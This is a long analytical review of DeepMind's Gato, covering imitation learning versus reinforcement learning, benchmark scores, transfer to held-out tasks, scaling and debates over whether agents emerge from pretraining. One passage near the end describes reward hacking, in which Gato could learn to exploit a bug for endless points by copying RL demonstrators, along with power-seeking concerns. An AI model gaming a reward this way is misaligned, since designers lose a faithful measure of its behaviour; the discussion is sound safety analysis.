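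Defenders of imitation replied that the method does not need RL teachers, and that it can be used when there are no trained agents available to use instead. Photographs and their captions can be collected without training a policy, and a person can demonstrate a task directly. A search program may find excellent chess moves but take far too long to use during a game, while a network trained on its moves can choose one at once. An agent's recordings can still be used if the agent is lost or belongs to a company that will not share it.

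Another of their examples was a demonstrator with information that the final system will not have. An agent in a simulator can read the exact position of every block, while a network that learns from its actions can be trained on only the camera images it would have on a real robot. The BabyAI program has a similar advantage because it can use information about the level that a player does not see. However, a better-informed teacher can be harder to imitate safely, because the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues analysed arises when a demonstrator acts on knowledge that is missing from the recording.

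The defenders also pointed out that random attempts could supply the data if someone made enough of them and kept the few that succeeded. This method needs no RL agent, but it still needs a measure of success, and it becomes impractical on long tasks. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 40 choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion. RL avoids many of these failed attempts by building on partial successes, which is one reason it was the obvious source of data for so many of Gato's tasks.

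The critics are right that Gato was not a triumph over reinforcement learning, since its control skills came overwhelmingly from agents trained with reward. The defenders' examples do show that this dependence came from a choice of data, and some later robot and game projects used human demonstrations instead. An imitator can also sometimes outperform its teacher by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. A single network would have a further advantage over separate agents if learning some tasks helped it learn others faster.

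Sourbut doubted that this was happening inside Gato. Inputs from different domains look so different that the network might identify the domain early on and then process each task more or less separately, much as the folder does. Sourbut proposed testing this by checking how early in the network a simple classifier could tell which task was under way. Early detection would fit the folder comparison but not prove it, because a network that shared skills between tasks would also need to identify the task. It would be more informative to disable the parts of the network most active on one task and measure how much performance fell on the others.

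### What cleaner evidence would look like

A better test would train the same network on the same tasks, changing only the source of the recordings. One version would learn from RL agents, as Gato did, and another from people or hand-written programs. Both would need the same number of episodes and similarly skilled demonstrators, since otherwise one version might do better only because it had more or better demonstrations. If the second version did as well as the first, reward-trained demonstrators would be unnecessary on those tasks.

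The researchers would need to test the filter separately by comparing a network trained on all the recordings with one trained only on the high-scoring ones. They would also have to decide when to stop training without using scores from the environment. They could use prediction error on held-out recordings, although a network with lower error does not always perform better.

To show that imitation is also more efficient than RL, a comparison would have to count the RL training and human work that produced the demonstrations, as well as Gato's own training run. It would then compare Gato with a single network trained by RL on all the tasks using the same total resources.

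Tests on unfamiliar tasks would matter most for claims about broad competence. Reed and colleagues held back four tasks from pretraining, only one of them an Atari game. Sourbut wanted more held-out tasks, including some from outside the domains in the training data, and wrote that real success on them would substantially change their mind. The demonstrations for such tasks would also have to come from people or hand-written programs, because if an RL agent must first master each new task, the method still depends on reward to discover how to succeed.

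## What kind of generality Gato showed

Reed and colleagues called Gato "a generalist agent", but a network can be a generalist in different senses. *Breadth* is the number of tasks that one set of weights can perform. *Transfer* is the gain or loss on one task from having trained on others. *Adaptation* is learning a new task quickly, either from demonstrations in the input or from brief fine-tuning. A system can have breadth without transfer or adaptation. The critics' alternative to Gato, a folder of separate agents with a program to pick the right one, could perform just as many tasks, but no agent would benefit from the others' training, and the collection would not learn a new task any faster.

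Breadth is useful in itself, for example on a robot with room for only one model, but the larger hope for systems like Gato is that learning some tasks will help with others. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, a review of research on agents with real or simulated bodies, described the promise of generalist agents as "knowledge transfer between tasks and modalities", along with easier instruction and quicker adaptation to new tasks. They called Gato the first big attempt at such a model, and judged from Gato's results that it "does not fully benefit from a shared framework".

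### Six hundred tasks, measured against uneven experts

Gato could perform a wide range of tasks. Reed and colleagues ran it 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the results. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, it scored above 50% on the expert-normalised scale, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is its demonstrator's level. The averages varied widely between domains.

| Domain | Average score | Individual tasks |
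|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2% | all but three levels above 80% |
| DM Lab | 91.4% | 254 levels, all with the same demonstrator |
| Meta-World | 87.0% | 35 of 45 tasks above 80%, but only 3 above 90% |
| Atari | 30.9% | human level or better on 23 games |
| Control Suite, from images | 26.3% | simulated bodies, seen only through a camera |

The skill a percentage reflects depends on how good the demonstrator was. The DM Lab agent had trained on only 18 tasks, so at least 236 of the 254 levels were new to it, and it may have played some of them too badly to deserve the label "expert". Suppose that on one level random moves earn 2 points, the demonstrator earns 4 and a practised person would earn 40. Gato could score 90% by earning 3.8 points, because the scale runs from the random score to the demonstrator's.

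An Atari score of 30% may reflect more skill than a DM Lab score of 90%, because the Atari demonstrators set a much higher standard. Each specialised in one game, and most played better than people. If random play earns nothing, a person earns 100 points and the demonstrator earns 1,000, then a network that earns 300 points scores only 30% despite tripling the human result. Gato could therefore average 30.9% on Atari and still reach human level on 23 games, with more than twice the human score on 11 of them.

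DM Lab also dominates the headline count. Gato passed 50% on every BabyAI level and on 44 Meta-World tasks. If it also did so on every DM Lab level, which its average there makes roughly plausible, these three domains account for 344 of the 450 or so successes, leaving a little over 100 among the other 259 tasks, or about two in five. Results on those other tasks were uneven. In the Control Suite, Gato scored above 80% on 18 of the 30 standard tasks when it received joint readings directly, but averaged only 26.3% when it had to work from images.

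Comparisons with single-task systems are more informative, and Gato did well in some of them. Reed and colleagues tested it on the real robot arm with five sets of block shapes that were absent from its training data, making 200 attempts per set. Gato stacked the blocks 50.2% of the time, compared with 49% for an earlier network trained only on stacking, also by filtered behaviour cloning. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that learning hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato noticeably worse at stacking. On BossLevel in BabyAI, Gato scored 75%, while two published systems trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90%. Those systems had a million demonstrations each, and Gato had 100,000. Gato had also trained on 100,000 episodes of every other BabyAI level, and transfer from the easier levels may have made up for some of the gap in demonstrations, though the tasks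 are very similar.

Gato's language skills are harder to assess because Reed and colleagues published samples instead of scores. The image captions are the first three that Gato produced for each picture, and they are mostly recognisable descriptions with odd mistakes. For a photograph of children eating pizza, one caption is accurate except that it refers to two boys. Reed and colleagues hand-picked the conversations and describe the replies as usually relevant but "often superficial or factually incorrect".

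Readers disagreed about how surprising the breadth was. In *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter concluded that anyone with specialised agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks could now make a single general agent just by turning those agents' data into tokens and training a transformer on it. Others thought this unremarkable, because a network of Gato's size could use a tenth of its parameters for each domain, and that would be about 120 million, a lot for robot control. Reed and colleagues' own Meta-World specialist fits this argument, since it mastered 50 tasks with only 79 million parameters.

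### Twenty-three games or forty-four

Atari gives the clearest measure of how much performance Gato lost by learning many tasks. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of the same size, 1.18 billion parameters, only on the 51 main Atari games. This specialist beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The specialist fell short only on the 7 games where the demonstrators were also below human level.

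One possible explanation for the specialist beating Gato on Atari is that Gato lacked capacity. It had to fit Atari into the same weights as robot control, text, captions and several hundred other tasks, and on this reading a larger network would have had room for everything. Reed and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that the result suggests "scaling Gato may result in even better performance". Sourbut listed that sentence among several examples of what looked like motivated reasoning. The specialist's win is weak support for generalist models.

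The other reading is *interference*, in which training on one task changes weights that another task relies on. A training step that improves Gato's captions may make it slightly worse at Breakout, so that it has to relearn what it lost. Rusu and colleagues had suspected the same problem in their multi-game DQN. The commenter on *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication* who found it "highly non trivial" that adding tasks did not reduce performance on earlier ones assumed that Gato had avoided this problem. The Atari comparison gives little support to that assumption. DeepMind also trained Gato on all the tasks together from the start, rather than adding them one after another, which is when networks are most prone to forget.

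The specialist may also have done better simply because it had more practice at the games. All of its training sequences came from Atari, compared with only 19.5% of Gato's, so it saw more Atari data unless its training run was much shorter.

If Gato had too little practice, training it longer at its present size would close the gap, whereas if it lacked capacity, only a larger network would. Interference is harder to isolate, because a larger network also has more room to keep tasks apart, but a gap that persisted in much larger networks with plenty of Atari practice would point to it. A more direct test would be to train the network briefly on one other domain and check whether its predictions on Atari get worse. Reed and colleagues report neither kind of experiment. The stacking result suggests that training on many tasks hurts performance more in some domains than in others, since the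 stacking specialist had no clear advantage over Gato.

### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

To study transfer, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the pretraining data, one from each of four domains. They then fine-tuned the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each task and measured its performance. Gato's context window was too short for prompting, which would have been a purer test of adaptation because it leaves the weights unchanged. Every result below therefore involves fine-tuning.

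The experiment compared four networks that differed only in what they had learned beforehand. One was pretrained on all of Gato's data, one only on data from the same domain as the new task, and one only on text and images, with no control data. The fourth started from random weights. Because each version needed its own training run, Reed and colleagues used a smaller network of 364 million parameters.

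| New task | Pretrained on all data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | best | second best | no better than from scratch |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | best, by a smaller margin | second best | worse than from scratch |
| Foraging for apples (DM Lab) | no better than same domain only | close to the maximum reward | better than from scratch |
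| Boxing (Atari) | worse than from scratch | worse than from scratch | worse than from scratch |

The pole and assembly tasks are the best evidence that Gato's broad training data helped it learn. On both, a network pretrained on all the data learned better than one pretrained only on the most similar tasks. The benefit probably came from other control data made of joint readings and motor commands, which several of Gato's domains supply, since neither task uses images. It did not come from language or photographs, because pretraining on those alone did not help on the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task.

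In DM Lab the same-domain network already came close to the maximum reward of 19. This left little room for improvement, so the result is a weak test of whether the other domains could help. Text and images did help a network that had seen no control data. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network to benefit from having learned to caption photographs. Sourbut agreed and proposed testing this by pretraining one network on everything except images and another on text alone. If neither network showed the benefit, it would have come from learning to recognise things in pictures rather than from some broader skill.

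On Boxing, however, the untrained network learned better than any of the pretrained ones, including the one pretrained only on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues attributed this to the game's images, which look very different from the rest of the data. A reader in the debate over the paper offered a more general explanation. An Atari game draws almost the same screens every time, so a network can play it well by recognising incidental details, such as a patch of colour in a particular place, that are useless in other games. Photographs of the real world vary in so many ways that a network has to learn features that are also useful elsewhere. If this is right, more Atari games might help only if they were much more varied, and adding real-world data would improve transfer more than adding more simulated tasks.

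Four tasks is a small sample, and each came from a domain that was otherwise well covered in Gato's training. Sourbut summarised the pattern as fast fine-tuning where the pretraining included closely related tasks, slow fine-tuning where it did not, and harm where unrelated data interfered. The pole and assembly results are slightly more favourable to Gato than this, because the additional domains helped there. Sourbut also warned against reading too much into small gains from unrelated data. A network with random weights spends the first part of its training moving those weights into a range from which it can learn efficiently, and almost any pretraining would complete this stage, which Sourbut called "burn-in". Pretraining could therefore make a network learn faster without giving it any knowledge relevant to the task.

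### New shapes, then new colours

With no further training, Gato could use a robot arm to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes about half the time. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned it on recordings of another agent, labeled the "expert" in their charts, stacking those same shapes. Gato matched that agent after training on 10 recorded episodes and did better with 100 or 1,000, though its performance dropped slightly with 5,000. The pattern was the same in simulation and on the real arm.

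The machine-learning researcher who writes as nostalgebraist pointed out that this did not mean a lightly fine-tuned Gato had caught up with the best reinforcement-learning agents, though some readers thought it did. The "expert" had learned to stack a different set of shapes and had never trained on the ones in the test. The benchmark measures how far a system can improve on that agent once it has some data on the new shapes, so the "expert" is the baseline. Reed and colleagues' charts also include a more demanding comparison, an offline RL agent trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, which they describe as an upper bound. According to nostalgebraist, earlier DeepMind work on the same task had shown that offline fine-tuning worked and that the results carried over to real robots.

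Learning from 10 episodes is quick, but the task changed only modestly. The goal, arm, cameras and colours stayed the same, and only the shapes were new.

In another experiment, Reed and colleagues changed the goal from stacking red on blue to stacking blue on green, and used new shapes. They fine-tuned Gato on 500 human demonstrations of this task, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record. Mixing in simulated demonstrations of the same task, at about 10% of the data, improved performance. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time on the real arm.

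A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. It moved consistently towards the blue block, sometimes picked it up and occasionally set it on the green one, but almost never completed a stable stack. It had learned roughly what to do but lacked the fine control that Gato had already learned from hundreds of thousands of red-on-blue episodes.

The gap between 60% and 0.5% shows that pretraining helped a great deal here, but not that broad pretraining was better than pretraining only on stacking. Reed and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind in Appendix I of the paper, for the task with new shapes. The network pretrained on the same domain did better than the one pretrained on all the data. For this robot, the Atari games, captions and walking tasks seem to have hurt performance overall, and most of Gato's adaptation probably came from its experience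 of stacking blocks.

### What the scaling curve can predict

Reed and colleagues trained Gato in three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. For each size, they averaged the expert-normalised scores within each control domain and then averaged across domains, so that DM Lab's 254 levels counted no more than Sokoban's single task. For any given number of tokens processed in training, the larger networks scored clearly higher.

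It is therefore reasonable to expect that a network a few times larger than Gato, trained in the same way, would do better on the same tasks. Extrapolating further is risky, because the curve has only three points and the largest network is just 15 times the size of the smallest. Scores should also level off near 100%, which is what a network would score if it copied its demonstrators perfectly. The comparison also somewhat favours large networks, since the largest needs about 15 times as much computation per token as the smallest. The same total computation could have trained the smallest network for about 15 times as long.

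The bigger limitation is that all the tasks in the plot were in the training data. A larger network might do better on them because it has learned skills that many tasks share, or because it has room to store each task separately in more detail, just as a set of separate specialist networks would improve if each were larger. Either would make the curve rise, but only shared skills would help with a new task. We therefore cannot use the curve to predict transfer or adaptation, although predictions about much larger Gatos often relied on it.

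Block stacking was the only new task on which Reed and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. In simulation, larger networks needed fewer episodes to adapt to the new shapes. The smallest was clearly worse than the others, and the middle one overfitted and got worse when it had only one episode to learn from. This is evidence that size helps adaptation, but only within a domain on which all three networks had already been trained. Reed and colleagues do not report how all-data pretraining compares with same-domain pretraining at each size, which would settle whether broad pretraining helps more as networks grow. If all-data pretraining did worse at 79 million parameters, equally well at 364 million and better at 1.18 billion, there would be good reason to expect a larger Gato to be general in the fuller sense.

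### Multi-purpose or general?

Sourbut called what Gato had achieved "multi-purpose". Sourbut thought only the architecture, which accepts almost any kind of data, deserved to be called general, and saw each trained network as a convenient package of separate skills. Sourbut expected some transfer between related tasks, because a network that has learned to represent joint angles or images well can reuse those representations. But Sourbut saw no sign of a general ability to plan or pursue goals that Gato could apply to an unfamiliar problem, and suspected that most of Gato's builders would agree.

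Reed and colleagues examined activity inside the network, but not in a way that tests Sourbut's suspicion that Gato handles each domain separately. They recorded the activity in the middle layer as the network processed short stretches of 11 tasks, then projected the results onto a two-dimensional map. Stretches from the same task clustered together, and clusters from the same domain lay near one another. Even the pole task, which the network had never trained on, appeared beside another Control Suite task. These clusters fit Sourbut's suspicion, but a network that shared skills between related tasks could also produce them.

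A blunter critique from nostalgebraist concluded that Gato had clearly packed many policies into one network and had clearly done nothing more. The second conclusion goes a little too far, because the pole and assembly tasks did benefit from other domains, though transfer was "mostly or entirely negative" in boxing and in the stacking comparison. The practical argument behind that conclusion is stronger. Pretraining on related tasks was already known to work, and Gato differed by adding unrelated ones. A developer who wants a good stacking robot can pretrain on one closely related task, on a family of similar tasks or on every dataset available. Gato took the last approach, but nostalgebraist thought the evidence put the best choice somewhere in the middle.

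Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, agreed that Gato was about what one would have predicted from earlier work, but interpreted the weak transfer differently. Kokotajlo would have been surprised to see much transfer in such a small network trained on so few tasks. He thought using a single network mattered because substantial transfer should eventually appear as developers trained larger models for longer on more tasks. Deitke and colleagues likewise relayed the hypothesis that enough scale, with a better formulation of the problem, would significantly improve generalisation.

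Nostalgebraist replied that improvement with scale is too low a bar, since by 2022 almost everything worth doing improved with scale. Broad training is worth choosing only if it beats using the same computing power to train a larger network on only the relevant data. Kokotajlo answered that he cared about a different question. A developer choosing a method for next month's robot needs to know what works best now, but someone forecasting AI's future needs to know whether the penalty for breadth shrinks as networks grow, and whether it eventually becomes a benefit.

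Gato's experiments don't show whether the penalty from training on unrelated domains would become a benefit in a larger model, because they measured transfer from those domains at only one size. Researchers later found such a reversal when they fitted scaling laws to models trained on several kinds of data. Small models trained on both speech and text did worse than separate models given the same amount of each. From those results, the researchers predicted the size at which combining the two would start to help, and a model of about that size did outperform the separate models. But speech and text have much in common, and none of these models had to control anything. Playing Atari Boxing and stacking blocks with a robot arm have much less in common, so the penalty for combining them might reverse only at a far larger size, if at all.

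## Whether agents emerge from pretraining alone

Gato mattered more to readers who expected transfer to improve with size. If one network could learn to act in hundreds of settings by predicting recorded actions, a much bigger one might become a capable agent in the same way, without later training on reward.

On 14 May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, replied to a sceptical column with a series of Twitter posts, which The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, referring to the pursuit of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as people. The Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* reported his view that Gato only needed scaling up. Its headline credited the claim to DeepMind as a whole, although de Freitas had presented it as his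 own opinion.

In his posts, De Freitas called for models that were safer, faster and more compute-efficient as well as larger, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". His list ended with "on/offline", which probably refers to online and offline learning. If so, he expected reinforcement learning (RL) to play a part, and even the most quoted advocate of scaling Gato may not have believed that prediction alone would be enough.

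Gwern, commenting on the forum LessWrong, was struck by how little effort Gato had taken. Gwern wrote that DeepMind had trained a fairly small transformer on some 600 tasks at once, "in about the dumbest way possible", and that it worked, with performance rising with size much as it had for language models. Kokotajlo was willing to call Gato an AGI below human level. Two days after Gato's release, a participant in an AI timelines workshop concluded in a post that, if that description was right, timelines were "extraordinarily short". The post relied on the misreading of the stacking result that nostalgebraist corrected.

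Soon after Gato's release, the forecast for the first general AI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was 2035, about a decade earlier than before. To count, a system had to pass a Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges try to tell it from a person. Gato may not explain the whole shift, because OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM had both come out in April, and a Metaculus timeline had already shortened by about five years that month.

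Part of the movement in forecasts had little to do with how Gato learned. An easier Metaculus question asked when a single system would handle both language tasks and a video game. One forecaster had predicted 2034 when the pooled estimate was 2042, and moved to 2026 on the news of Gato. The forecaster's main doubt had been whether any laboratory would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and would have done so even if DeepMind had trained it by RL. Yudkowsky mocked the Metaculus forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", since the trend had been visible for years. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had not entered a scorable forecast of his own.

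### The argument, reconstructed

Nobody in these debates set out the whole argument from Gato to the claim that agents emerge from pretraining, so the version below is a reconstruction from what several people wrote.

1. A network trained only to predict tokens can act competently in many environments.
2. A system that acts in this way is an agent.
3. With a larger network and more data, the same training will extend that competence to new tasks.
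4. Developers can get the data.

"A Generalist Agent", by Reed and colleagues, makes most of the case that Gato shows broad competence can come from imitation without reinforcement learning. The paper calls Gato an agent in its title, hypothesises that more data, computation and parameters could extend the approach towards any task of interest, and concludes that scaling and refining it can produce a useful general-purpose agent. De Freitas and Gwern emphasise scale. Hardly anyone argued at length that the necessary data could be obtained.

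Most of Gato's training sequences were recordings of something acting, and its loss measured how well it predicted those actions, so "emerge" is an odd word for how it learned to act in many environments. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its input is a better case of emergence, because its builders trained it only to continue text. Gato would have been similarly surprising if it had acted competently in a kind of environment from which it had no recorded actions. The version of Gato pretrained only on text and images came nearest to testing this, but that pretraining helped on only one of the four held-out tasks, and even there the network needed demonstrations.

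### Acting and pursuing a goal

Gato is an agent if producing actions that change what it observes next is enough to make it one, but a thermostat also meets that definition. The older worry about agents concerned systems that choose actions because of the results they expect.

One LessWrong commenter argued that Gato lacks a mechanism for pursuing *instrumental goals*, the intermediate aims that a system adopts because they help with its final one. A system that pursues goals can infer that having X would help and then try to get X. Gato, the commenter argued, merely imitates the behavior in its training examples from similar situations.

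Gato's tests on the robot arm are weak evidence on whether it can plan, because they changed the blocks' shapes and colours, which demands some flexibility but no new kind of step. A planner and an imitator behave differently only when success needs an intermediate step that no demonstrator took. Suppose someone covers the red block with a cup before the arm starts stacking. A planner that can predict what happens when the arm lifts a cup will remove the cup first. An imitator whose recordings contain no cups has nothing to copy, and may treat the cup as an oddly shaped block. But if the recordings include arms lifting cups off blocks, the imitator will lift the cup too, and its behaviour will look the same as the planner's.

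Gwern argued that Gato might be able to plan. Gato is a generative model trained to predict tokens, and predicting so many episodes one step at a time might have taught it to simulate what would happen if it acted differently. This argument is good for Trajectory Transformer, which learned to predict every number in an episode, but much weaker for Gato, whose loss left out the observations. In another discussion, Gwern was unsure how closely Gato's training resembled that of such models. Gato may still have learned to represent the consequences of actions, if that helped it predict a demonstrator's next move, but its loss did not directly measure whether those representations were accurate.

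Trajectory Transformer also shows how little it can take to turn a predictor into a planner. Its goal-seeking comes from search, which a developer adds after training with a modest amount of code. Strictly speaking, then, the agent did not emerge from pretraining alone. But pretraining supplied nearly all of what the agent needed, so building only predictors is not a reliable way to avoid building agents.

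Nostalgebraist objected to the word "agent" for a different reason, arguing that Gato was no more an agent than a cloud drive full of good specialised models, and that prompting it was like picking a file from the drive. For a new task, a person still had to collect data and fine-tune Gato, whereas even a weak AGI, Nostalgebraist wrote, "would know how to finetune itself". The Next Web column that provoked de Freitas had similarly likened Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than a game that people can play in 600 ways.

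Comparing Gato to a hard drive of separate programs casts more doubt on its generality than on its agency. A chess program on that drive may search millions of positions for a winning line, which makes it a planner, though a very narrow one, and storing it beside 600 other programs would not change that. Even if Gato had shown strong transfer between all its tasks, it could still have been a pure imitator. Kokotajlo replied that the drive would lose its appeal once a single network began generalising to new tasks with few or no examples. That answers the objection about generality but leaves open whether the network would be pursuing any goal.

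Nostalgebraist's remark about fine-tuning bears on agency. In every experiment on a new task, Reed and colleagues decided what Gato should learn, found the demonstrations and trained Gato's weights on them. An agent in the stronger sense would have noticed that it was failing and acted to correct it.

A comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a non-technical explainer from 2022, lists the "standard concerns about agents" as applying to Decision Transformers: power-seeking, *reward hacking* (getting a high score by means the designers never intended) and inner optimisers, which are networks that learn to run their own search for some goal. Unlike a Decision Transformer, Gato isn't prompted for a high score, but it can still learn reward hacking from the RL agents it imitates. If an RL agent finds a bug that yields endless points, its episodes will easily pass a filter that keeps the highest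 returns, and Gato will learn to exploit the bug even though it isn't trained to maximise points.

Reed and colleagues warn that transfer between domains could carry a behaviour into the wrong setting, such as fighting learned from arcade games. A robot that punches because its surroundings resemble a boxing game is dangerous even if it has no goals.

### Whether Gato could learn by trying

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that Gato could plan also objected that it does not learn from its own attempts. An RL agent that fails can try something else and update its policy based on the result. Gato's weights change only when somebody trains it on new data, which it does not generate itself, so failing repeatedly at a task does not improve its later attempts.

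Gwern replied that frozen weights do not rule out learning at run time. GPT-3 picks up tasks from its input even though its weights are frozen too. Gato had trained on Meta-World and Procgen, which researchers use to study how systems adapt to new tasks, and on the kind of varied real-world data that seems to have given GPT-3 this ability. The extra memory DeepMind added when running Gato would also help.

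In principle, broad competence can come from imitation without reinforcement learning. For example, a network with fixed weights could choose among five slot machines, using an input that records which machines it has played and what each one paid. If it trained on recordings of players who experimented for a while and then settled on the best machine, the most likely continuation of "machine two paid nothing, machine four paid twice" is another play on machine four. By imitating players who were learning, the network has learned to use earlier results to choose its next play.

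Gato lacked two things that this requires. The first is enough room in its input for the results of earlier attempts. As the commenter answered, a window of about a thousand tokens cannot hold what Gato has found out for very long. On the stacking task, the window covers about a third of a second, so a failed grasp drops out of it before the arm tries again. The extra memory extended this somewhat, but not on the real robot, where Gato worked from a single timestep.

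Gato's raw training data contained long histories of trial and error, but DeepMind filtered out the weaker episodes and cut the rest into short sequences. Even with a much longer context window, Gato would have seen few examples of learning, in which a player fails, changes its approach and does better. A dataset that kept each agent's episodes in order, including the bad ones, would be a fairer test of Gwern's claim, though someone would still have had to run the trial and error to produce it.

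Prompting did not significantly help Gato in new environments, which supports the pessimists' view of Gato itself. This result is weak evidence about models with a context window a thousand times longer.

### What more scale could be expected to do

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to de Freitas's posts the same day in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the belief that bigger systems lead to general intelligence "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but conceded that the name was unfair to de Freitas, who knew that size alone was not enough. Marcus had long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, alongside neural networks. He wrote that recent models looked brilliant and then made errors no person would make, and that he would take either of his children straight to a neurologist if they routinely made such errors.

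Marcus's clearest example was DALL-E 2's failure to draw a red cube on top of a blue one. Gato's robot arm did stack red on blue, but every stacking episode in its pretraining had that goal, so Gato could succeed without understanding any description of it. Its success therefore doesn't answer Marcus. A better answer is that image generators now draw such scenes easily, so the failure reflected a limit of 2022 models rather than of neural networks trained on large datasets.

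Marcus also cited Gato's mistakes, but these are weak evidence about scaling because DeepMind had kept the network small so that it could control a robot. His better argument was about induction, that success with one strategy on some problems does not guarantee success on all of them. He thought neural networks still failed in the ways critics had described in 1988. He agreed with Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher who saw little sign in Gato that scale alone would lead to "human-level generalisation". Shanahan's doubt is narrower than Marcus's and easier to defend, since Gato's scaling curve covered only tasks in its training data.

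Scott Alexander took the other side in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a reply to Marcus's criticisms of the GPT models. He wrote that for about ten years researchers had expected each increase in scale to be the last one that helped, and each time they had been wrong. He argued that the flaws of much smaller models gave little reason to think a brain-sized GPT wouldn't reason as well as a brain, though he did not insist that it would. This seems right about flaws that shrink with every model, but the argument depends on a record of past improvement. For transfer between unrelated control tasks, Gato provided only one data point, which was discouraging.

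Less than four years before Gato, getting one network to play 57 Atari games even at a mediocre level took careful engineering. One method, PopArt, rescaled the rewards so that games with big scores did not dominate training. Gato learned Atari along with its other tasks and needed no such engineering. Gwern concluded that the difficulty of learning many tasks at once disappears when the network is big enough, another "blessing of scale".

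The switch from reward to imitation may account for much of what Gwern credited to size. PopArt addressed an RL problem, in which one network has to learn many games from rewards of different sizes. Gato only had to copy players who had already solved their games. In 2015, Rusu and colleagues had already successfully distilled ten Atari players using networks far smaller than Gato. Still, the Atari specialist's clear win over Gato suggests that the difficulty had not disappeared altogether.

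O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* grants that Gato confirmed the hypothesis it was built to test, that one agent could do many tasks and adapt to more with little extra data. It then asks how far that success extends to "loftier ambitions". The title refers to a false peak in mountaineering, which looks like the summit until the climber reaches it and sees higher ground behind.

A reader asked whether a bigger Gato would eventually be able to do every job in the economy, but only after training on every job. The commenter who had called Gato a mimic expected it to improve steadily and predictably as DeepMind added parameters and demonstrations. Other methods would then overtake it, because they could use strategies that Gato would need enormous resources to imitate. The commenter's example was Dreamer, an RL system that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The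 commenter thought most of the intelligence in a scaled-up Gato would come from its demonstrations, and only a little from the algorithm.

The argument for emergent agents depends mainly on whether a large network extracts general skills from its recordings or mostly memorizes its training data. If it learns general skills, new tasks will need few recordings or none, and scale will achieve what de Freitas hoped; otherwise, each new ability will need its own demonstrations. Gato's results on the pole and assembly tasks offer some support for general skills, while its results on the boxing task offer some support for memorization.

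A member of DeepMind's safety team argued that combining many tasks in one "generic agent" was uninteresting if the agent was worse at most of them and could do nothing new. It would be interesting if a person could get a robot to do a task by drawing an arrow on an image, because no combination of existing specialised systems offered that. Gato did not seem to have any ability of this kind. The researcher expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be more economically useful for a while, with single networks gradually taking over the simpler tasks as data and computing power grew.

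On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader thought Gato pointed slightly towards a future of specialised AI services, like the one Drexler had described, because it was not generally better than specialist models. Gwern took the same mediocre results as strong evidence for single general agents. He argued that GPT-1 had not been the best at much either, and that what mattered was whether the method scaled and whether its problems were easy to overcome. They disagreed about whether to compare Gato with the specialists of 2022 or with the early members of a family of models that later became very good.

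In late 2025, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that the argument was over and his side had been right. AI systems have improved so much since then that this looks premature as a judgement on what large networks can do. De Freitas's critics may still have been right about pretraining alone, because developers also train today's leading agents with reward after pretraining.

### Where the recordings would come from

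Training a bigger network on more recordings would require someone to produce them. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that text and images are easy to collect from the web, but that no dataset of comparable size existed for control. They hoped that growing interest in offline RL would produce larger datasets, and pointed to recordings of online games and human drivers. They also suggested learning from video, which is plentiful online. But video shows what happened without the button presses or motor commands that caused it, and those are the only control tokens Gato learned to predict.

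A developer who wants an agent to be competent at new tasks needs recordings of many different tasks, which are far harder to get than a large number of tokens. Gato's robot arm generates some 3,100 tokens a second, at about 156 tokens per timestep and 20 timesteps a second. One arm running day and night would match the roughly 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training in about three years, and a hundred arms would do it in under two weeks. But most of those tokens would describe nearly identical pictures of the same table, and only 5 in every 156 would be actions.

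The shortage is worse for long tasks. The LessWrong commenter who thought of Gato as a mimic wrote that an imitator would need recordings of very long projects, such as founding a company or a religion, to persistently pursue a goal like building an AGI. The commenter thought this impractical. Recordings of AI researchers over weeks or months might produce an imitator that made vague progress amid a lot of flailing, but the commenter doubted that enough people would record their work in sufficient detail.

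This scepticism led to the most precise predictions anyone made about Gato's future. A reader had asked what would happen if DeepMind made Gato 10, 100 or 1,000 times bigger and increased the amount and diversity of its data by the same factor. Heim estimated that the original run cost $49,000. Computation grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so each tenfold step would cost a hundred times more. The table treats diversity as the number of tasks.

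| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Tasks | Cost at 2022 public rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1.2 billion | 0.5 trillion | 604 | $49,000 |
| 10 times | 12 billion | 5 trillion | about 6,000 | $5 million |
| 100 times | 120 billion | 52 trillion | about 60,000 | $490 million |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 trillion | 520 trillion | about 600,000 | $49 billion |

DeepMind could easily have afforded the training run for the 10-times version of Gato, at less than half the estimated cost of PaLM. Getting enough tasks would be harder. Scaling the Atari portion a hundredfold would take 7,900 Atari environments, many times the number of games ever made for the console, and each would need its own demonstrator.

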